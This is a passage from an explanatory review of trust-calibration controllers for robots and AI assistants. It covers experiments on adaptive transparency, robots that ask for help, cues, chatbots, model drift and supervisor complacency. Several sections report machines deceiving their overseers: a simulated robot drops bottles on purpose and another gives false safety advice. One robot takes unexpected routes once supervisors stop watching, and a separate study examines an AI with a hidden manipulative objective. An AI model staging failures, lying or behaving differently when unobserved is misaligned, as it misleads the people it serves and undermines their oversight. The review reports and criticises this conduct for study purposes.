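Akash and colleagues then tested the controllers on new participants. In one study, 100 people each completed one mission with high transparency throughout, one with the 0.50 controller and one with the 0.95 controller. In another, 97 people used the 0.91 controller, fixed medium transparency and fixed high transparency.

The adaptive policies fell between fixed low and fixed high transparency in both decision quality and response speed. Fixed high transparency gave the best decisions but the slowest responses. The 0.91 controller produced better decisions than fixed medium transparency but slower responses. As the weight on decisions rose, the results moved closer to those of fixed high transparency. A designer can therefore tune the trade-off between quality and speed, but no controller improved on every fixed display in both respects.

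It is uncertain how much the estimates of trust and workload contributed. A controller that chose between low and high transparency by coin toss for each building would probably also have produced intermediate results. Akash and colleagues did not test one, so their experiment can't separate the benefit of responding to a person's state from the effect of showing the images some of the time.

They do acknowledge another problem, which is that they fitted the model to missions in which transparency stayed the same, but the controllers sometimes changed it rapidly from one building to the next. A display that keeps changing may affect trust and workload in ways that the data from those missions don't capture.

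### A robot that asks for help

A machine can also influence trust by choosing when to act alone. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *When To Seek Help*, studied a simulated robot that collects objects from grocery shelves under a person's supervision. For each object, the robot either tries by itself or asks for help, in which case the supervisor steers its arm with a joystick. The supervisor can also interrupt an attempt that looks likely to fail. The team gains 3 points if the robot succeeds alone, 1 if it asks for help and none if the supervisor interrupts, and loses 4 if the robot fails. The robot succeeds with 97% of easy objects and 75% of hard ones, which have obstacles in the way.

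Mangalindan and colleagues fitted a model with two levels of trust, high and low, to the behaviour of 33 students, after excluding six others for reasons such as constantly checking their phones. For easy objects, trust hardly affected whether the supervisor let the robot try. For hard objects, the supervisor let it try 94% of the time when trust was high and 43% when it was low.

Under the resulting policy, the machine never asks for help with an easy object, and asks for help with a hard one unless the probability that trust is high exceeds about 0.73. This threshold follows from the average points for each choice. Attempting a hard object without interruption earns 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average. Multiplying by the chance that the supervisor allows the attempt gives 1.175 points when trust is high and 0.538 when it is low. Asking for help earns 1 point, so attempting the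 object earns more on average once the probability of high trust exceeds about 0.73.

The algorithm gave future points almost full weight, yet it arrived at the break-even point for a single object. Concern for later trust seems to have made almost no difference to when the robot asked. One reason may be that asking is a weak way to build trust in this model. After the robot asks for help with a hard object, low trust turns into high trust with a probability of 0.13, compared with 0.64 after it succeeds with one on its own. The 0.13 has a standard error of 0.17, so the data from the first experiment do not rule out that asking has no effect.

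In a second experiment, 18 people each worked with this robot and with one that never asked for help. The median score was 84 with the robot that sometimes asked and 69 with the one that never did. Average trust, measured by questionnaire, was 44.0 beforehand, 44.9 after working with the robot that never asked and 50.7 after working with the one that sometimes did. This is better evidence that asking at the right moments can raise trust, although people may also have trusted the robot that asked more because the team did better with it.

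Some of the advantage in points may have been luck. At the stated success rates, a robot that tried every object without interruption would average about 81 points, and according to the model no policy could average more. The median of 84 suggests that the robot was lucky or that the supervisors foresaw some of its failures.

The choice of baseline matters too. Mangalindan and colleagues calculated that, ignoring trust, an attempt at a hard object was worth 1.02 points and a request for help 1 point. Because of this 0.02-point difference, the baseline robot never asked for help. The experiment did not include a robot that always asked for help with hard objects, which would have done nearly as well by the same calculation and needed no estimate of trust.

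### Planning several steps ahead

Another way to decide when to ask is *model predictive control*, a standard engineering method in which a controller keeps revising a short plan:

1. Estimate the person's current trust from their behaviour.
2. Predict how trust and reward would develop over the next few steps under each possible sequence of actions.
3. Find the sequence with the highest total reward.
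4. Carry out only its first action, observe what happens and return to step 1.

Suppose the same points apply and the chance that the supervisor allows an attempt at a hard object equals their trust, currently 0.85. An attempt is then worth 1.25 × 0.85, or 1.06 points, slightly more than the 1 point for asking. Suppose also that asking raises trust by 0.10, while attempts leave it unchanged on average. Over three objects, three attempts would earn 3.19 points, while asking once and then making two attempts would earn 1 + 2 × 1.19, or 3.38. A robot that planned one step ahead would therefore attempt the first object, but one that planned three steps ahead would ask for help with it. If the supervisor then did something unexpected, the robot would make a new plan.

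This method has also been tested with people, who supervised an object-collecting robot while following a moving target. The controller represented trust and engagement with the target as two numbers. Its linear equations set each number to part of its previous value plus an amount that depends on the latest events, much as in Lee and Moray's equation. The controller estimated both numbers from the supervisor's interruptions and tracking performance, without asking for ratings, and planned five trials ahead.

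Supervisors' engagement in another task mattered at least as much as their trust. In the fitted model, a supervisor who scores 5 on both lets the robot try a hard object 57% of the time. Raising trust to 8 increases this to 71%, while raising engagement to 8 increases it to 82%. Someone absorbed in another task may leave the robot alone because they aren't watching it, and a controller that tracked only trust would then overestimate how much they trust the robot.

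The robot always tried easy objects. With hard ones, it asked for help whenever engagement was below about 5. Above that level, it asked if trust was low and tried if trust was high. For most participants, it scored higher than a robot that always tried, with medians of 65.75 and 57. Supervisors interrupted it 16 times, compared with 23 for the robot that always tried. That robot was again the only baseline, so the result is stronger evidence for asking for help at some point than for the controller's particular timing.

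### Cues only when trust is misplaced

A system can also intervene only when a person's trust seems wrong. *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation* (Okamura, 2020) does this by comparing three probabilities: the machine's competence p, the person's estimate of it p̂, and the person's chance of success by hand h.

- **Over-trust:** p̂ > h, although h > p
- **Under-trust:** p̂ < h, although h < p

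The first inequality in each line comes from the person's behaviour. If they leave a task to the machine, they presumably think it would do better than they would. The second has to come from the system's information about the task and the conditions. When the two conflict, the person receives a *trust calibration cue*, a short signal to reconsider.

The method needs no questionnaire, but it can't distinguish overrating the machine from underrating oneself. Suppose p is 0.5 and h is 0.75. A person who correctly rates the machine at 0.5 but rates their own skill at 0.4 gets the same cue as a person who rates the machine at 0.9. The method also ignores errors that don't affect the choice. Someone who rates a 90% reliable machine at 99% gets no cue if their own success rate is 75%, because they should use the machine anyway. In this respect the method is closer to the outcome standard than to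 the gap standard.

Okamura tested the cues online with a simulated drone that photographed roads. At each checkpoint, participants either let the drone look for potholes automatically or examined the photograph themselves. Automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in bad weather. An on-screen indicator showed this reliability throughout. In the first experiment, one group received no cues and four each received a different kind. The table shows how often participants inspected by hand, and how often the result was correct in bad weather.

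| Cue | By hand, good weather | By hand, bad weather | Correct, bad weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Unhappy cartoon drone | 20% | 37% | 62% |

People without cues barely reacted to the storm, even though the indicator showed that the automatic inspection had become much less reliable. The written message, "This choice might not be a good idea", had the largest effect, and only the people who saw it inspected by hand significantly more often than the group without cues.

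The differences in accuracy between the five groups were not statistically significant, but they are close to what one would expect from the participants' choices. People who inspected by hand in bad weather were right 86% of the time, so the expected accuracy is about 58% for the group without cues and about 73% for the group with the message. The analysis covers 116 of the 194 participants, because the other 78 steered the drone too far off course to finish in time.

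A second experiment, with 70 people, used the written message in weather that changed twice. When good weather turned bad and then good again, people with cues inspected by hand 19%, 50% and 22% of the time in the three periods, compared with 23%, 28% and 26% for people without cues. When bad weather turned good and then bad again, the cues also helped people return to the automatic inspection in the good period. But by the last period, people without cues had learned to inspect by hand nearly as often as people with them (63% against 71%).

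Cues for under-trust could improve accuracy less than cues for over-trust. In good weather, the automatic inspection was right 88% of the time, and a separate group who inspected everything by hand was right 83% of the time. In bad weather, the automatic inspection was right 50% of the time and people 79%. The method treats the 5-point gap in the same way as the 29-point gap. A version that compared expected gains and losses could skip the cue when the difference is small.

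The third experiment replaced separate inspections with continuous flying, which is closer to driving a partly automated car. The 32 participants could take over from the autopilot at any moment, and the system assessed their reliance over the previous 12 seconds. The drone strayed an average of 2.39 metres from its course with cues and 3.51 metres without them, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. On autopilot alone it strayed 2.72 metres, so participants without cues seem to have made the flight less accurate by intervening, mostly because they took over too often in good weather.

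In all three experiments, Okamura controlled the weather and so knew in advance whether the person or the machine was likely to do better. The cues were therefore good advice, and participants could improve by following them without changing their opinion of the machine. There is some sign that participants learned more than to follow the cues. In the first experiment, the share of the written-message group that triggered a cue fell from 45% at the tenth checkpoint to 7% at the fifteenth, although most of the fall came at the fifteenth. Outside an experiment, a system would have to estimate both p and h, and poor estimates would lead it to push people towards the worse option.

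*Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (2023) tests an algorithm that reduces the number of cues by predicting how each would affect a person's reliance and providing only those likely to matter. When the experimenters left out cues at random, people got worse at choosing between the AI and their own work as the number of cues fell. The decline was significantly smaller when the algorithm chose which cues to leave out. Random selection is the right comparison because both groups can receive the same number of cues and differ only in whether a prediction guided the selection. The armour experiment lacked such a comparison.

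The content of a cue can also depend on whether people trust the AI too little or too much. When their trust is low, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) gives them reasons why the AI may be right, and when it is high, reasons why the AI may be wrong. Its experiment on high trust sets out to compare giving these counter-explanations selectively with giving them every time, because constant counter-explanations might teach people to reject good advice too. Henrique and Santos suggest that their indicator could also mark cases in which people should decide without seeing the AI's opinion, but nobody has yet used the indicator while making a decision.

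### A threshold on the trust gap in a chatbot

Most of these systems handle narrow tasks where success is easy to define. The chatbot that Ding and colleagues built on a language model helps with legal, financial and hiring decisions, where the trustworthiness of an answer is much harder to judge. It intervenes when its estimates of the person's trust (H) and of its own trustworthiness (M) differ by more than 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial tasks or 0.08 for hiring. It can show the user a fixed warning and can also instruct the language model to explain or correct its answer.

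Fifteen people used the chatbot in a loop that was only partly automatic. Without their knowledge, an observer judged the evidence that determined M, inserted faults and decided when to send instructions to the language model. The software calculated the gap from these judgements. A working product would have to recognise weak legal arguments and missing sources automatically, which is the hardest part of the job.

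The starting values were a problem because they put all 15 sessions in "under-trust" before anyone had seen an answer. Ding and colleagues set M to 0.925, the language model's score on a general knowledge test, while H started at 0.658 on average, based on a questionnaire. The fixed message for under-trust says the system performs well and users can rely on it. With thresholds this small, the chatbot would have been in a state that called for intervention at 103 of the 144 recorded steps.

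Timing also distorted the gap. The observer lowered M before a faulty answer reached the participant, but the software could update H only after the participant rated the answer. In one legal session, a fault cut M from 0.73 to 0.49 while H stayed at 0.88, which the system recorded as severe over-trust. One step later, after the participant had seen the answer, H fell to 0.65. A controller that responds immediately to such a gap may warn people about a mistake before they have a chance to notice it.

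The warnings alone seem to have had little effect. When a warning appeared by itself during over-trust, H stayed the same on 21 of 26 steps. When the observer also sent an instruction to the language model, H changed on 19 of 21 steps across all states, rising on 14 and falling on 5. During over-trust, corrections narrowed the gap on all six occasions, while explanations that only added information did so on one of four.

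Corrections succeeded by this measure partly because the observer recorded each one as evidence that the system was trustworthy, which raised M. M reflected the observer's judgement of each event and not a measurement of the output, so it does not show whether the corrections improved the answers. Still, the underlying idea is sensible, because a designer can reduce over-trust by making the machine better as well as by making the person more doubtful.

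The observer also tended to step in after H had fallen, so H might have recovered anyway. Ding and colleagues present the study as a test of the design, not of its effect on users. For the next version, they propose collecting the evidence automatically, checking M against known faults, and randomizing the type and timing of interventions.

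## Whether to maximise trust, performance or accurate belief

A trust controller chooses the actions that best meet its objective, so the choice of objective matters more than the equations for trust. The designers of the chatbot wanted to narrow the gap between trust and trustworthiness, while Akash and colleagues penalised lost time. A designer could also set the controller to maximise trust.

Suppose a coding agent gets 80% of its changes right. A review takes $10 of the programmer's time and catches every fault, while a fault that gets through costs $100. Accepting a change unread loses $20 on average, so reviewing is better unless competence is above 0.90. But this programmer is in a hurry, and accepts changes unread whenever perceived competence is above 0.75. The controller can show the agent's successes, its full record or its failures:

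| Display | Perceived competence | Programmer's response | Average cost per change | Error in perceived competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 0.95 | Accepts unread | $20 | 0.15 |
| Full record | 0.80 | Accepts unread | $20 | 0 |
| Failures only | 0.60 | Reviews | $10 | 0.20 |

A controller that maximises trust shows the programmer only the successes, and one that minimises the error in the programmer's belief shows the full record. A controller that maximises joint performance shows only the failures, which leaves the programmer with the least accurate belief of the three. This programmer would still be the best calibrated on Henrique and Santos's proposed measure, which counts the reward lost through misplaced trust.

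Performance and accuracy conflict here because the programmer uses the wrong cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.90, the full record would also lead to a review, so explaining to the programmer what a fault costs would remove the need to distort the record. Even then, maximising performance alone would not favour the full record over the list of failures, because the cost would be $10 with either.

Designers can also choose other objectives. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes decision aids that optimise either the accuracy of people's decisions or how much people learn about the subject. Accuracy improved consistently, but learning improved only in some cases.

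### A robot that drops bottles on purpose

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, compared two of these objectives for a robot arm that clears a table. The table holds three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time the robot reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or step in and move the object themselves. The team earns these points:

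| Outcome | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model puts trust on a scale from 1 to 7. After each event, new trust is a multiple of old trust plus a constant and some noise, and both numbers depend on what happened. Successes raise trust and failures lower it, with a larger drop when trust was high. Trust in turn determines b, the person's estimate of the chance that the robot will succeed with a given object. The probability that they let it try is

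S(b × points for success + (1 − b) × points for failure)

where S is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. With b = 0.5, a person lets the robot take a bottle 62% of the time but the glass only 5% of the time. The robot can therefore build trust on bottles even with a doubtful partner. Chen and colleagues fitted the model to data from 222 people, and it predicted their choices slightly better than a model without trust, though it also had more parameters.

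They then tested the resulting policy with 201 people online and 20 who worked with a real robot arm. The trust-aware robot moved the bottles first and the glass last, while a comparison robot that ignored trust started with the glass. Teams with the trust-aware robot scored significantly more points, and online participants stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. Average trust did not differ significantly between the groups, so the advantage seems to have come from people trusting the robot at the right moment. Because the robot never failed, there was also little conflict between raising trust and making it accurate.

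The goals conflict when the robot is bad at something. Chen and colleagues simulated a robot that fails with the glass 90% of the time. Each attempt loses 7.8 points on average, so the team does better if the person steps in. They also reduced the reward for a bottle to 0.3 points and allowed the robot to fail deliberately.

The robot that maximised performance reached for the can first, to test how much the person trusted it. If the person let it continue, it dropped the bottles to lower the person's trust before reaching for the glass. Dropping all three bottles loses at most 0.9 points, so it is worthwhile if it makes the person about 12 percentage points more likely to step in for the glass.

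The robot that maximised trust reached for the glass first, because trust was lowest at the start and the person would probably step in and never see the robot fail. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this robot averaged −1.65 points, compared with −1.36 for the one that maximised performance.

The trust-maximising robot was almost bound to score fewer points, because the other robot's policy was optimised for points in the same model that generated the runs. The robots' methods are the more useful finding. The trust-maximising robot hid its weakness with glasses, while the other made itself look bad at moving bottles. The second robot had to do this because the arm could not speak and the model used a single number for trust in all the robot's abilities. A written warning that the robot usually drops glasses could have had the same effect without any dropped bottles.

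Zahedi and Sreedharan (2021), in *Trust-Aware Planning*, provide evidence from people that the most trusted robot need not be the best one. In each of ten rounds, participants either watched a robot or earned extra points by labelling images. The robot could take the route they expected or a cheaper one that looked wrong on their map. Always taking the expected route built trust fastest, but the combined cost of the robot's work and the monitoring was much lower when the robot did so only while trust was low. (The reported averages are 3,170 and 156. The reported spread is too large for the reported significance test, so the size of the difference is uncertain.)

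Under this policy, the robot saves surprising routes for when the supervisor has probably stopped watching. A supervisor who had seen only expected behaviour would have little evidence about the behaviour they no longer check. Zahedi and Sreedharan justify the policy by assuming that the robot's map is correct, and add that a robot with an uncertain map may need to avoid building complete trust.

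Trust matched performance even less closely in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026). Teams with an unreliable robot had the highest trust of any scenario, although they completed only 33.4% of their tasks. The simulation probably exaggerated trust in the unreliable robot, because successes changed trust more than failures did, contrary to what most experiments have found.

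### When false advice becomes the best policy

A controller that maximises performance can also learn to give dishonest recommendations. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulates a robot that scans 15 sites for threats and recommends whether a person should wear heavy protective gear. The person's trust follows the Beta model described earlier, with failures weighted twice as heavily as successes. The probability that they follow a recommendation equals their trust.

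The result depends on what people do when they don't follow the robot. In the *disuse model*, they ignore it and use their own judgement, based on an advance estimate of the danger. In the *reverse psychology model*, they do the opposite of what it recommends.

If the robot puts the chance of a threat at 80%, the simulation's penalties for injury and lost time average 58.8 points with the gear and 89.2 without it. The table gives the expected penalty for a person whose trust is only 0.2 and who initially put the chance of a threat at 60%.

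| Recommendation | Reverse psychology | Disuse |
|---|---|---|
| Wear the gear (honest) | 83.1 | 68.5 |
| Don't wear it (false) | 64.9 | 74.6 |

Under reverse psychology, the false recommendation lowers the cost by 18 points, because the person will probably do the opposite and wear the gear. The resulting cost of 64.9 is the same as an honest robot would achieve with a trust of 0.8. Distrust is then as useful to the robot as trust, and only middling trust hurts performance. False advice also usually turns out to be wrong, which lowers trust further and makes it more predictable that the person will do the opposite. In the simulation, the robot gave false advice when trust was low and even when it was slightly above neutral, because failures lowered trust faster than successes raised it.

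Under the disuse model, false advice only wastes the robot's better information, so the optimal policy was honest. The manipulation therefore came from an assumption about people. Guo, Shi and Yang cite research on reverse psychology between people, but they did not test whether anyone responds to a robot this way.

Their remedy is to add a bonus to the objective whenever the robot's recommendation proves right and so raises trust. At site k the bonus is

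λ(k) = 80 / (1 + e^(0.5k))

which falls from about 30 points at the first site to 6 at the fifth and 0.04 at the last. With a trust of 0.4, false advice in the example above would save 6.1 points. Honest advice is right 80% of the time instead of 20%, so its expected bonus is higher by 0.6 × λ(k). This is 18 points at the first site, enough to make honesty pay, but only 3.6 at the fifth. (The simulated robot also plans for later bonuses, which strengthens the incentive.) The bonus corrected the robot's behaviour when trust started near neutral, but the robot still manipulated people at the last site, where it had no future trust to gain.

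The bonus had little effect on performance when people started with high trust. When they started with trust of 0.33 and did follow reverse psychology, the bonus lowered the average score with an accurate robot from −768 to −833 and raised final trust from 0.22 to 0.35. But when the robot wrongly assumed reverse psychology and people simply ignored the robot, the bonus improved the score from −809 to −763, so it also gives some protection against a mistaken model of people.

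A bonus for being right does not always reward good advice. If a threat is 10% likely but would be fatal, the robot should recommend protective gear, even though this advice will seem wrong nine times in ten. A large enough bonus would teach the robot to stop giving such warnings.

Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, found that robots can also have an incentive to exploit trust when people infer a robot's goal from its actions. If people trust that each action is the best one for that goal, a robot that takes this into account can use their trust to pursue the goal more efficiently. The effect on people is not always bad. In their user study, when the robot assumed that people trusted it, its behaviour was more communicative and people were more involved.

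### The manipulation objection

These examples suggest a more general argument against steering trust:

1. A trust controller treats a person's belief as a variable to set, as a thermostat treats the temperature of a room.
2. Some of its inputs work by withholding evidence or staging it.
3. The party that chooses the target may gain if people trust the machine too much.
4. A trust controller can therefore give people beliefs that serve someone else, and that they would reject if they knew how they had acquired them.

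The first premise is true by construction, but it doesn't show by itself that anything is wrong. A good teacher also plans what pupils will come to believe, and gives them reasons they can examine. The argument depends more on the second premise, which clearly applies to the robot that drops bottles on purpose and to the false advice about protective gear, but much less to a display that simply adds a sensor reading.

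The third premise depends on who runs the system. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that AI designers have an overriding incentive to maximise usage, as a proxy for profit, rather than the benefit to users. People's preferences may reinforce this incentive. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated responses from a sycophantic AI, one that tends to tell people they are right, about 9% higher in quality than responses from a non-sycophantic one.

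Harmful trust can also develop without anyone intending it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a *trust trap*, in which an assistant matches a user's past preferences so well that the user trusts it and relies on it more. Its growing influence then keeps the user attached to those old preferences.

### Replies to the objection

One reply is to allow only truthful inputs. This rules out staged failures and false recommendations, but it still allows selection, such as showing only the agent's successes. *Adjust for Trust* shows why designers may not want to ban selection altogether. In its experiments, doctors accepted 26% of an AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. Choosing explanations to suit each person's level of trust helped the people making the decisions, reducing inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. But the experiments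 relied on participants reporting their trust, and attempts to infer it from their interactions with the AI were not accurate enough.

Selective information can influence people even when they know it has been selected. The theory of *Bayesian persuasion*, which *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) credits to Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), studies how someone can influence a rational person by choosing in advance what information to reveal. In *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy*, Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong (2025) give the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and, without further evidence, would acquit every defendant. The prosecutor publicly commits to an investigation that flags every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent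 ones, and reports each result honestly.

The investigation flags 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of defendants, and half of those flagged are guilty. If the judge convicts when the odds are even, she convicts 60% of defendants, twice the share who are guilty. Only the prosecutor benefits, because although the judge's beliefs are well calibrated, her verdicts are correct 70% of the time, the same as if she had acquitted everyone.

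Peng and colleagues use the same method for a better purpose. Their self-driving car signals by nudging forward at a junction so that human drivers take more care. They add a trust parameter, θ, the weight a person gives to the new evidence as opposed to their previous belief. No investigation can change the judge's verdict if θ is below 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. Low trust therefore offers some protection against persuasion, but it also blocks useful evidence.

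Another reply is to penalise errors in the person's belief. In the coding example, showing only failures saves $10 but creates an error of 0.20, so a penalty of more than $50 per unit of error makes showing the full record the better choice. Someone still has to set the penalty and measure the agent's competence. The penalty also depends only on the person's final belief, not on how it was produced. If a programmer puts the agent's competence at 0.95 when it is 0.80, a staged failure might correct the belief as well as an honest report would. A penalty on errors about competence also doesn't cover false beliefs about the machine's goals, such as the traveller's belief that the holiday assistant is on their side.

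Disclosure addresses the means more directly, because staged evidence persuades people much less once they know it is staged. A partner who knows that the robot dropped a bottle on purpose learns little about its skill. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested live disclosure on 488 people who asked an AI for advice without knowing that it was pursuing a harmful objective. Without labels, people's beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards that objective on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.3 points (78% less) for people who saw labels identifying the AI's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives.

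Disclosure had a smaller effect on people's intention to follow the advice than on how ethical they thought the AI was. General trust in AI fell in both groups, so exposing one manipulative system may not restore trust in honest ones. Smith and colleagues also cite evidence that disclosure can backfire, for instance by making people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrust. Disclosure would not help the judge, who already knows everything about the prosecutor's method and motives.

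In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), 25 people guided a robot arm that guessed which object they wanted. Revealing its guess helped the person and the robot agree on the goal, but showing its full range of guesses with probabilities did not consistently improve agreement or trust.

Another answer is to let someone other than the system's operator set the target. In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) propose aiming for trust that is good enough for the mission, which can mean raising or lowering it. The team agrees beforehand when the robot will act alone and when people will take over, and people still make the decisions about values. Taking more control of the robot also reduces the trust the task requires, so the team can sometimes have enough trust without changing anyone's beliefs.

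This makes over-trust for profit less likely, but whoever sets the target still has their own interests. An employer may want programmers to trust an agent because it pays for the time they spend on reviews. Webb and Hunt include commanders and political decision-makers among the people whose values count, and their interests may differ from those of a rescuer standing next to the robot. A well-chosen target also doesn't prevent the controller from reaching it with staged evidence.

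*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) goes further and removes any incentive to change beliefs. In its example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. Taking the long path earns 1 point, while pushing the person into a river and taking the short path earns 10. The method scores each plan as if the person would stay on the path whatever the agent did, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path.

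Applied to trust, the method would score each display as if it had no effect on the programmer's trust. A display could still change trust as a side effect, even though the controller would have no incentive to change it. In a simulation of content recommendation, the method slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues add that experiments can't identify the required effects over more than one step without further assumptions.

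This remedy also removes a trust controller's original purpose, since it can no longer aim to raise or lower trust. The controller can still adapt to the existing level of trust, much as Mangalindan and colleagues' grocery robot did.

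## When competence shifts and supervision weakens

A trust controller depends on a model of the person and the machine. Most of these models assume that the machine's competence is stable, that supervision is equally effective at every level of trust, that the machine performs the same whether or not anyone is watching, and that one set of parameters fits everyone. Each of these assumptions can fail. Sometimes adding a term repairs the model, but sometimes the single quantity it describes no longer exists.

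### The same name, a different machine

In spring 2026, many users of Claude Code complained that it had got worse. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) quotes a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, who wrote that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the agent faster. On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. On April 16, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse. By April 20, it had undone all three. Developers who called the same models directly from their own programs saw no decline, so the agent's competence depended on the whole product, not only on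 the model.

Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problem. A broader set of tests later showed that the instruction about length caused a 3% drop. If an agent's success rate falls from 90% to 87%, a programmer needs the results of about 670 changes to have an 80% chance of noticing, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days.

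Providers also change deployed systems on purpose, and often. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to AI models. One name, "deepseek-chat", covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. Only two of the nine publish a central list showing which version each general name currently refers to.

Ten releases in nineteen months is about one every two months. A programmer who gives the agent 50 changes a month would see about 100 from each release. Showing that the agent gets 99 in 100 right takes about 300 faultless changes. Collecting those would take six months, and by then the model would have changed about three times.

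One way to discount old evidence is to weight each result by the chance that it came from the current version. If each change has a 1% chance of being followed by an update, a result from n changes ago gets a weight of 0.99ⁿ. This is 0.37 for a result 100 changes old and 0.05 for one 300 changes old. The weights of an endless record add up to 100, so no amount of history counts for more than about 100 fresh results.

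Knowing the date of an update improves the estimate further. Suppose an agent succeeds 190 times in 200, and a new version then succeeds 40 times in 50. A plain count gives a competence of 0.92, and the weighted record gives 0.89. A programmer who knows when the update happened can start a new record from that date, which gives 0.80.

Competence can also fall without any update if the work changes. The agent described earlier gets 95% of routine changes and half of complex ones right. It therefore succeeds 86% of the time when a fifth of the work is complex, but only 72.5% of the time when half of it is. Growing trust may itself cause such a shift. The Decoder lists more ambitious tasks among the likely reasons Anthropic's agent now works for longer stretches on its own.

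An update can raise an AI's average accuracy and still do harm. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes trust as a mental model, learned over many interactions, of which inputs an AI will handle correctly. Suppose an agent gets 98% of interface changes and 60% of database changes right, so a programmer accepts the first kind unread and reviews the second. A new version gets 90% of each right. With equal numbers of each, its average accuracy rises from 79% to 90%, but if the programmer still accepts interface changes unread, the faults in every 50 of them rise from one to five.

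*RADE* (2026) proposes detecting such changes by running a fixed set of requests through both versions and measuring the share whose outcome differs, for instance because one version answers and the other declines. This share needs a baseline, because even a single version can give different answers to the same request. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of GPT models in which this happened 2.8% or 7.0% of the time. A difference of 5% between two versions could therefore mean little. The measure also misses a wrong answer that replaces a right one, since both count as answers.

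Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) report a much larger change in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They compared their own October 2025 test of ChatGPT-5 with a benchmark's results from August. Both tests used the same 14 opening prompts and the same model name. In August, behaviour such as flattery and reinforcing delusions was roughly ten times as common as behaviour such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. In October, the second kind was roughly ten times as common as the first, so an average over the two months would not describe the behaviour in either month.

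A fixed version with fixed settings still has a p for a stated kind of task, and the models need only keep a separate record for each version or discount old evidence faster. There is no single p to estimate for a name that keeps referring to different systems.

### Supervisors who stop seeing faults

Two related findings suggest that the effectiveness of checking depends on how much the supervisor trusts the machine, but the cost model m + (1 − p)L·exp(−km) represents it by a constant, k. *Automation complacency* is insufficient monitoring of a machine that seems reliable. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it. In one study, every pilot who received a false automated instruction to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced the power.

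*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why better machines can be harder to supervise. The paper, which is mainly about industrial plants, points out that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Operators who rarely run the plant by hand also lose the skill to do so, and they lack an up-to-date picture of its condition. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to build that picture, but someone who takes over in an emergency has no time to do so.

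Bainbridge also noted that companies install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. Automatic control can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control. Bainbridge therefore suggested that the most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, may require the most operator training.

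The cost model shows how expensive a loss of vigilance can be. The table gives the best amount of supervision in each case when L = $100.

| Competence | k | Best supervision | Faults that get through | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.50 | $3.22 | 2 in 100 | $5.22 |
| 0.90 | 0.25 | $3.67 | 4 in 100 | $7.67 |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | $0.89 | 4 in 100 | $4.89 |

Halving k raises the minimum cost from about $5.20 to $7.70, although the machine has not changed. If the supervisor stayed alert, competence would have to fall from 0.90 to about 0.66 to raise the cost as much. After k halves, increasing spending on checking from $3.22 to the new optimum would reduce the total cost by only about 3 cents. The last row illustrates Bainbridge's irony with a better machine that produces half as many faults but makes its supervisor half as effective, so that twice as many faults get through.

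Recent research on coding agents shows how supervisors miss faults, but it does not show that trust is the cause. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code with a hidden defect, or code that visibly failed its checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others misread evidence of it. In earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, one described becoming "mindless" after a system had done well.

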